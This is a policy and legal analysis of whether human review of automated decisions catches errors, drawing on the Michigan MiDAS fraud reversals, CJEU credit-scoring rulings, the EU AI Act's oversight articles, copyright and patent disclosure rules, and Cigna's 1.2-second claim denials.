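In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came when teams made decisions, and that teams gained when they created content. It adds that teams did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

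Most of those experiments used older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024. Teams therefore still fell short with newer AI, but the two sets of studies hardly overlap and the margins of error are wide, so the difference does not show that teams have become worse.

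These averages are only a rough guide to legal review. They cover many kinds of collaboration between people and AI, such as brainstorming, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results varied greatly between experiments. The benchmark is also demanding, because it picks the better performer after the results are known. Still, a legislator would be wrong to cite the gain of 0.53 to justify mandatory review, because that figure shows that AI helps people. A requirement of human validation assumes that people improve the AI's output, and the average result does not support that assumption.

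### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The system resolved many cases alone and referred others to an investigator, which allows a rare comparison, outside the laboratory, of decisions made with and without human involvement.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that had gone to an investigator. (People often quote a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State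 review* (2016) reported.)

The figures leave out anyone the investigators cleared, so they do not show how many errors the investigators caught or whether review halved the error rate. If 85% of the accusations sent to investigators were false, as in the other cases, and the investigators never dropped a true one, they must have dropped about 86% of the false accusations to end up with 44% false findings. But MiDAS may have sent them different cases. If 44% of those accusations were false from the start, the investigators may not have caught any errors.

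Nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud got past some form of human involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why, for the first 14,454 such cases the agency reviewed that year. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven could seem to have had wages in all thirteen. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who followed it would have confirmed the computer's mistake however carefully she read the file, so reviewing individual cases does little to catch errors caused by a faulty rule that the reviewer also has to apply.

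Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator could have caught many of these errors by contacting the claimant earlier. Most reversals in the full review concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The computer could find an overpayment in the wage records, but those records contain little evidence of what a claimant intended.

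### What a reviewer can add

Defenders of human review can reply that no single average catch rate applies to all reviewers. A reviewer may know facts that the system lacks, and the system may make its errors in the cases she judges well. The best evidence for this comes from child protection, where social workers have minutes to decide which reports of abuse to investigate.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 families in the United States. For some families, teams of about five workers could consult an algorithm that scored a child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20, but they did not have to follow it. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

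The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The algorithm used past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported and could consider whether an investigation would help. Their notes suggest that having the score let them focus on recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of families.

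This is strong evidence that people can improve on a system that sees only part of the case, but weaker evidence about current AI systems, which could also read the caller's report. Still, many agencies will have good reasons not to let a system phone people or open every record, and workers at those agencies will keep their advantage.

People may also contribute where the AI fails outright. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and they improved with AI help even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But they worked through the questions with the AI, which is more than most reviewers do with a finished draft.

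Reviewers can also find AI errors harder to catch when the errors are plausible. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher if the suggestion was plainly out of place than if it was a near miss. If better systems make fewer absurd mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to see. Reviewing everything would then be harder to justify, because there would be fewer errors to catch and reviewers would catch a smaller share of them.

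The defenders' most promising answer is to review fewer cases. Suppose the housing system gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong but can flag 100 as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 errors. The caseworker who made things worse by reviewing everything now corrects 7.5 errors on average and wrongly overrides 1.7 correct decisions, leaving about 14 errors. Over the whole caseload, her catch rate drops from 50% to 37.5%, but her false override rate falls proportionally much more, from 2% to under 0.2%. She also has ten times as long for each claim. If the extra time let her catch 70% of the errors she saw and wrongly override only 1% of the correct decisions, about 10 errors would remain.

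Reviewing only the doubtful cases requires the system to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. No one reviews the five errors outside the doubtful group until a claimant complains, and those may be the cases the system rated with the most confidence.

### Patents, awards and other gaps

Calculating the share of errors that reviewers catch requires knowing the correct answers, and nearly all these experiments had them. Three trained assistants had worked out the correct result in the law students' cases beforehand by majority vote, and the doctors' cases had a correct diagnosis.

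Patent examination often has no single correct answer. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) treats disagreement among examiners as a range of defensible outcomes, and uses simulated examiners to map it. If two competent examiners can reasonably disagree about whether an invention is obvious, changing an AI's decision may neither correct an error nor introduce one. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) asked people about the human's part in examples of AI-assisted inventions. Their answers bear on who should get the patent, but not on whether a chemist who approves an AI's molecule would notice that it was toxic. The question of catching errors hardly arises for pictures, because copyright does not depend on their quality.

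Some points in arbitration have right and wrong answers, such as whether a contractor finished before the deadline, but no published experiment seems to have measured how often arbitrators catch a planted error in an AI-drafted award. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds the same gap across legal work. Courts have told lawyers to check AI drafts carefully after more than 1,500 cases of invented material, but research barely describes how often legal AI tools fail, how badly, or how easily a reader can tell. An invented precedent is comparatively easy to catch because the reader can look it up. It is much harder to notice an argument that the system left out, since nothing in the draft points to it and the arbitrator has to go back to what the parties wrote.

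The experiments were also short. The students reviewed cases for part of an evening, and the Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes. An official who has approved 4,000 correct decisions in a row may pay less attention to the next one, or may have become very good at spotting a wrong one. Michigan's figures cover nearly two years of real work, but not the cases that would show which happened. Even that kind of record is unlikely to appear for arbitration awards, because courts generally do not correct an arbitrator's mistakes of fact, so nobody counts them.

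## What a reviewer must do for the review to count

Michigan's investigators took part in thousands of fraud cases and still let false findings through, so a law that only requires human involvement may achieve very little. Regulators usually want reviewers to have the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. Some also require them to be independent and to give reasons.

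### What the reviewer needs

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. Since 2010 the Basque Country has used the EPV-R tool to estimate how likely someone is to commit severe violence against a partner. It was meant for police officers, but judges later began to use it too. The EDPS reports that both groups often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. A judge may have heard hundreds of such cases without knowing how often a low score turns out to be wrong. Research has found that showing reviewers examples of a system's past mistakes can reduce automation bias.

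Lack of information was one of several problems in Poland, where job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the way the system presented its results made them hard to check against the individual case. A housing benefit caseworker would have the same difficulty if she saw the system's note of a second income at the address but not the form on which the tenant mentioned her brother.

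The time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to judge. She can see at a glance whether a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows a driving offence. Social media moderators often have only seconds to assess a post that software has flagged, even when the decision needs more time.

In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied. The group is an imperfect example because it advised on the system and did not review individual grades. The Polish advisers formally had the authority to override, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

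Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why a reviewer's independence matters. From 2016 to 2019 it compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. An independent reviewer can be an employee, but must be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it.

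A reviewer who lacks any one of these will probably fail, however much she has of the others. Written reasons are a partial exception, because a reviewer can spot a mistake without writing anything down. They matter mainly to other people, who need to know what a decision was based on to contest it or check the reviewer's work.

### When a credit score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each automated result. It did so in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts.

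In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

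The judges held that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and software alone had calculated this score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score also affected the woman significantly.

The judges wanted to avoid a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would have to explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

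Suppose a loan officer reads every application and signs every refusal, but almost always refuses when the score is below a certain level. Her signature no longer keeps the process outside Article 22, because the automated decision was made before the file reached her. SCHUFA may then produce the score only if one of the three exceptions applies and the safeguards for that exception are in place.

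Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision depends on what its clients do with it. The judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender who weighs the score against an applicant's income and savings, and often departs from it, might fall outside the ruling.

The judgment gives no figure for how often is often enough, and a figure would be hard to choose. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could result from rubber-stamping, or from officers investigating every case thoroughly and finding the system right 95% of the time. The sensible test is whether the score causes the outcome, although a court may have little evidence of this beyond how often the two match.

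It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when a single agency runs the system and employs the reviewer. The judges emphasised that three parties were involved, and an agency that runs its own system can't claim that someone else holds the explanation. But a score that practically settles a benefit claim affects the claimant just as much whoever calculated it, so a court would probably extend the ruling to this situation. The EDPS, whose paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, recommends that organisations presume a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

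### What the person affected must be able to understand

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the reasons a person must be given for an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

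According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must be concise and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

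For the tenant with the brother, a good explanation would be that the system counted the wages of a man at her address and would otherwise have granted her €400 a month. She would see the mistake immediately. The judgment gives the person affected a right to such an explanation, and an official who reviews the claim needs at least as much information. An official who cannot find out why the system refused the claim can neither judge the refusal nor explain it.

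However, an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw an incorrect recommendation with an easily understood explanation. An explanation seems safer if it points the reviewer to something she can check, such as the line on the form where the tenant names the man. Even then, it will not reveal a faulty rule that the system applied correctly, such as Michigan's averaging of wages.

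### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk systems can make human oversight possible by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to take, or doing both. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is the weakest, because awareness of the bias does not prevent it. Wrong recommendations misled the Pakistani doctors despite their training.

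An inspector can test a stop button, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that it is hard to define when an overseer has recognised automation bias or understands a system well enough. Tests for compliance are likely to be complex, according to the paper.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. Neither article mentions time or independence. An agency could assign 400 claims a day to a trained official with full authority and argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that "support" includes time, and that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed.

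Article 14's strictest rule requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, so a second person who countersigns the first one's report would not satisfy it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A weaker rule still bars police who search recorded material from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

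These are only duties on providers and deployers, so a breach does not by itself void a decision. Article 14 contains no rule on validity, even for the two-person check.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 2026, postponed them. European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

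- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and helping judges or arbitrators apply the law to the facts;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the first date are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A benefits agency that installs a system in 2027 could run it for nearly three years before Article 14 applies. Until then, a claimant has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

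### Three regulators' definitions

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is the right aim but an awkward legal test. The caseworker who raised the number of errors from 20 to 30 would fail it even if she had studied every file. The test also depends on a reviewer's results over many cases, so nobody could use it to determine whether a particular refusal had received a meaningful review. The definition is more useful to an agency deciding whether to employ reviewers at all.

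In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers, all of which an auditor can check. The toolkit still refers to Article 22, which Parliament has since replaced, but these expectations would fit the new law's "meaningful human involvement" equally well.

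California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025).

An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially "facilitates" human decisions. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that it narrowed the definition after public comments, partly to make the rules simpler for businesses. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), but businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions,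 such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

A business that meets the three conditions is exempt from that part, including the duties to give notice and explain the technology's logic. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception. It gives companies a reason to employ real reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A Californian lender would be exempt if its employee analyses each file, even if the employee almost always follows the score. In the EU, the same practice could make the score itself an automated decision.

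| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | EDPS | ICO | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Expertise, and training that includes past failures | Knowledge, experience and training | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Must be able to interpret the output | Clear explanations and confidence scores | Treats lack of interpretability as a risk | Output and other relevant information |
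| Time | Only if "support" includes it | Sufficient time | Manageable caseload | No express rule |
| Authority | Can disregard or reverse the output | Can override without fear of consequences | Can challenge decisions | Can make or change the decision |
| Independence | No express rule | Intentions that fit the role | Required | No express rule |
| Reasons | No duty on the overseer | May have to explain a rejection | Logged, especially for overrides | No duty in the definition |

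If an agency asks for reasons mainly when a reviewer overrides the system, the reviewer can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, so a tired official will tend to agree. The agency could require one sentence in both cases, naming the document that settled the matter.

### Ways to organise the review

Reviewing every case is the simplest arrangement but often the worst use of time, because it leaves staff at the housing benefit agency less than ten minutes for each claim.

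Reviewing a random sample costs far less, but it mostly shows how common mistakes are rather than correcting them. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims, and officials thoroughly re-examine a random 2,000 and find 40 wrong decisions. The agency can then be fairly confident that between 1.4% and 2.6% of all its decisions are wrong, but it has corrected only 40 of roughly 2,000 mistakes. The EDPS also warns that officials usually review a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting a small group can go unnoticed. If 1% of claimants are foster carers, only about 20 of them will be in the sample, so the agency would have to sample such groups more heavily.

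Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers fails if the system does not detect that a case is unusual, or if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over. Having people review a random sample of the cases it classified as clear would show how many errors are missed.

A reviewer who records her own judgment before she sees the AI's answer cannot simply copy it. Some radiologists already work this way. But she has to do the whole job herself, which in the Nevada plan would mean going back from five minutes to about three hours. An agency can get part of the benefit by doing this only in its random sample. Comparing officials' first and final answers would show how often seeing the AI's answer leads them to abandon a correct one.

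An agency can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and the screener learns at once whether she caught them. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. The tests take up working time, and an agency needs a fair number of them to estimate an official's catch rate. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The planted errors must also be as plausible as the system's real mistakes. In benefits cases, the agency should use fictional claimants so that a test that goes wrong doesn't leave a real family without rent money.

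Two reviewers cost twice as much as one, and their value depends on what happens when they disagree. The table assumes that they work independently and that each catches half of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones.

| Errors left in 1,000 decisions | System makes 20 errors | System makes 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 200 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 116 |
| Two reviewers, either can change the decision | 44 | 82 |
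| Two reviewers, both must agree to change it | 15 | 150 |

If the system is poor, it is better to let either reviewer change a decision, but if it is good, errors fall only when both must agree to the change. The answer changes again if all 1,000 decisions are refusals, 20 of them are wrong, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Letting either reviewer grant the claim then does the least harm, equivalent to about 64 wrongful grants. But a single reviewer already reduces the harm from 100 to about 70, so a second adds little for the money.

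Reviewers are also not fully independent of one another. Two officials who learned the same mistaken rule will both confirm it, and one who sees a colleague's approval may look less closely. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence and those who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. It considers sequential review well suited to administrative decisions that leave time for reflection, but parallel review protects better against copying.

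### A benefit decision and an arbitral award

The housing benefit agency can combine several of these methods. Suppose the system again pays 85,000 clear claims and sends 15,000 refusals and unclear claims to officials, who have 16,000 hours a year between them. If they spend 50 minutes on each claim instead of just over an hour, that takes 12,500 hours. Checking a random sample of 2,000 automatic payments at an hour each takes another 2,000 hours, and officials can record their own answers first in those cases. Adding 500 fictional test claims to the difficult ones takes about 420 hours. A second official could use the remaining 1,080 hours to review about 1,300 refusals, such as those that could lead to an eviction.

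For this arrangement to work, the officials need the tenant's original form and permission to phone her, and their managers must not judge them by how many claims they close. The officials have a quarter of an hour less for each difficult claim, but the agency learns how often the system and its own staff are wrong.

Most of these methods work less well for an arbitral award. Auditing a sample of past awards could improve the software, but it would rarely help a party who had already lost. Planting an error in a live draft would risk leaving it in the signed award, so an arbitration association would have to test its arbitrators on closed cases. The software could flag doubtful issues, but the arbitrator must decide the whole dispute, including the issues it didn't flag.

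Adding a second reviewer is expensive. A tribunal of three arbitrators costs roughly three times as much as a single arbitrator, which makes little sense in the small disputes that AI is supposed to make cheaper. A less expensive model is that of the International Chamber of Commerce, whose court of arbitration examines draft awards before the arbitrators sign them. The court can point out issues of substance but leaves the decision to the arbitrators.

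Recording a judgment before reviewing the system's analysis seems the most promising method for awards. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, the arbitrator edits the list of key issues before she comments on the system's analysis of them. At that point she could read the parties' own submissions and write a provisional answer to each issue, with a sentence of reasons. If she later changed her mind, she would have to identify what in the analysis had persuaded her. This would take up some of the time the parties hoped to save, perhaps a day in a dispute with half a dozen issues.

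By then she would have read the system's account of the case, which might have influenced her. The parties' comments on that account offer some protection, since each side has every reason to notice if its best argument is missing.

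## Whether the requirement can be enforced

An arbitrator who spends a week on an AI-drafted award can issue the same document as one who signs it unread, so the award alone can't show whether the arbitrator reviewed it. The same can be true of pictures, patent applications and refusals of housing benefit. Detection software doesn't help much, because at best it shows that a machine took part, which people often admit anyway, but not whether a person read the draft and agreed with every word.

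Whoever holds the evidence of human involvement usually has a reason to misrepresent it. An illustrator knows how much of her picture came from a generator, and she can claim a broader copyright by not disclosing it. An insurer knows how long its doctors spent on a claim, but its patients don't. Occasionally the party with the evidence benefits from showing that human involvement was missing. In Pintarich's case, the tax office avoided being bound by its own letter by showing that no official had made a decision, and he could hardly have proved otherwise.

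### What applicants tell the Copyright Office

American copyright arises when a person creates a work, without registration. But the owner of an American work must normally register it before suing. If she registers it within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are correct.

The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) explains that the Office generally accepts an applicant's facts without investigating, unless they are implausible or conflict with something the Office or the public already knows. Since March 2023, the Office has told applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. A few words on the form are enough. The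 Office also says that people who registered such works earlier should correct their registrations. By January 2026, it had registered thousands of works made with AI. That is probably a small share of the works the rule covers, though nobody can count the applicants who didn't disclose their use of AI.

Jason Allen's application of September 2022 named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. He had openly entered the picture at the Colorado State Fair as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and the Office had not yet published its guidance on AI when he applied. The Office learned that he had used AI because the picture had become national news, and it learned about the images in Kashtanova's comic book from social media. It would probably have registered a similar work from an applicant who had won no prizes and posted nothing online.

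Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a registration certificate that contains a false statement still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant knew the statement was false and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the applicant must actually have known of the error, and that an honest mistake about the law is an excuse. An artist who sincerely believes that 600 prompts made her the author has not lied by calling herself the author, even if a court later disagrees. She has less of an excuse if she ignores a clear instruction to disclose AI material.

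Defendants will often struggle to prove what an applicant knew. Loeb & Loeb's *Boyd v. Webster* (2026) describes a dispute over a song in which the court declined to find two registrations invalid at the outset, because the pleadings contained no facts showing a knowing and material inaccuracy. Someone who suspects undisclosed AI use is in the same position until they can obtain the artist's files.

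The penalties are also mild. Knowingly making a false statement of a material fact is a crime, but the maximum fine is $2,500, whereas a court can award up to $150,000 for one wilfully infringed work. Kashtanova's replacement registration covered as much as it would have if she had disclosed the AI images at the start. The greater risk comes in a lawsuit, where an owner whose registration fails may lose the case and have to pay the other side's lawyers.

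The holder of a false certificate can also profit from it before any court reviews it. A company called Iviliia registered 22 artworks from the game *Melon Sandbox*. An examiner asked how it had acquired the first four, accepted the answer and registered them. Ducky, which claims to own the game, alleges that Iviliia used the certificates to extort fees from third parties and to ask Apple and Google to remove the game from their stores. In a reply to the court, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) advised that it would have refused the registrations if it had known that Iviliia owned no rights in the artworks when it applied. The dispute does not involve AI, but somebody who registered a thousand generated pictures as her own could try the same thing, and a small licence fee would cost many of her targets less than a lawyer.

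### The inventor's oath

Every inventor named on an American patent application must normally sign an oath or declaration that she believes she is an original inventor of what it claims. A wilfully false statement can carry up to five years in prison. Examiners seldom check whether the oath is true, and they would find little evidence in the application if they did, because it describes the invention and not how anyone thought of it.

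Any real test therefore comes in litigation, which only a small percentage of patents reach. A company sued for infringement can demand the inventors' emails, notebooks and prompts to show that no human conceived the invention. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, because American law presumes that a granted patent is valid. A court can usually correct a patent that merely leaves out a human co-inventor, but not a patent on something no human conceived, because there is no inventor to add. If the owner lied to get the patent, the court can refuse to enforce any of it, including the claims that people did conceive.

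Evidence of who conceived an invention may be better when an AI system was involved than in ordinary disputes between inventors. A chemist's exchange with an AI system usually leaves a transcript, unlike a conversation between colleagues at a whiteboard, and the provider sometimes has a copy on its servers. If a molecule first appears in the system's answer, the transcript comes close to settling who thought of it. However, the system will not object if someone takes credit for its idea, as a colleague might.

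Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends that inventors write down their own ideas before running AI tools, record why they chose or changed an output, and keep timestamps and version histories. This is sensible advice for honest companies, but a less honest one could keep the notes that help its case and let the transcripts expire. Courts can already penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but the patent may be ten years old by then. A duty to keep the transcripts for as long as the patent lasts would close most of this gap, and would cost very little because the company already stores the patent file.

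### Evidence that somebody reviewed a decision

Agencies and insurers make thousands of decisions, so their records can reveal patterns that a single picture or patent cannot. The most useful records show who opened a file, when and for how long, and what they changed.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers will have to keep those logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified the match. The Act does not expressly require this for benefit decisions, so a log could comply without showing whether an official looked at the claim. A deployer could also delete the log after six months, before an appeal that takes eight months is decided.

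A claimant can look for evidence of human review herself. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people may generally find out when and for what purpose an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. If a tenant learns that nobody opened her file before the agency refused her claim, she has strong evidence that no official considered it, but a record that somebody opened the file doesn't show whether they read it.

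Regulators and auditors can examine the agency's figures as a whole. An override rate reveals little by itself, as with the Spanish police officers who followed VioGén in 95% of cases. But suppose an official approves 1,000 refusals without changing one, and an auditor re-examines them and finds that 20 were wrong. If the official caught half of all errors on average, independently of one another, her chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. The auditor can fairly conclude that the official either was not reviewing the refusals properly or shared the system's mistake about the rules.

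Short review times are harder to explain away. If reviewers spend an average of *m* seconds on each case, the share of cases that received at least *t* seconds cannot be more than *m*/*t*. A very low average therefore shows that few cases could have been reviewed properly, but a high one proves little, since an official can leave a file open without reading it. If she knows that managers watch her override rate, she can also raise it by changing a few trivial details a week. It is much harder to fool an auditor who redoes some of the cases.

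### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Cigna had a list, called PxDx, of the diagnoses that qualified particular tests and procedures for payment. If the diagnosis on a claim did not match, a computer flagged the claim for refusal. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

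According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that average, at most 1% of the claims could have received two minutes or more. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the refusals. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

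Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to answer detailed questions. Its defence is that the tool speeds up payment. *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials*, in Becker's, quotes a spokesperson who said that PxDx automatically pays correctly coded claims, leaves doctors more time for complex ones and cannot prevent care, because it is used only after treatment. Cigna also told Becker's that the technology was over a decade old and used no AI. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI or an algorithm makes little difference to whether a doctor decided the claims, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as the output of a neural network.

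Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients go that far, and in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal.

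Genuine review would have made refusing small claims less profitable for Cigna. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a medical refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a doctor's review costing even $200, Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims. A human review requirement can therefore protect patients even if the reviewers rarely catch a mistake, because it makes small claims expensive to refuse, but only if it is enforced.

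### What the courts have decided so far

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. The main ruling is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in a case brought by six patients. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Judge Dale Drozd had to assume that most of what the patients alleged was true.

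Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Drozd held that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California law that allows only a competent health professional to deny requests on grounds of medical necessity, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that federal employee benefits law overrode the California law, but Drozd disagreed because the California law regulates insurance.

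Three of the six patients nevertheless lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters. The patients believed that Cigna routinely concealed its use of the system, but had no evidence. Cigna may well be right, but if it were wrong, the patients would have had great difficulty proving it because Cigna kept the records.

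The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatment, but he let them try again. Showing that no doctor reviewed a claim therefore does not show that the insurer should have paid it.

The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) from August lists only two of the six patients as plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger group, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that a lawsuit over another insurer's algorithm, filed in November 2023, has also survived a major challenge and forced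 the company to turn over internal information. Litigation can therefore uncover evidence that review was missing, but it takes years, and few lawyers would sue over a single $350 blood test.

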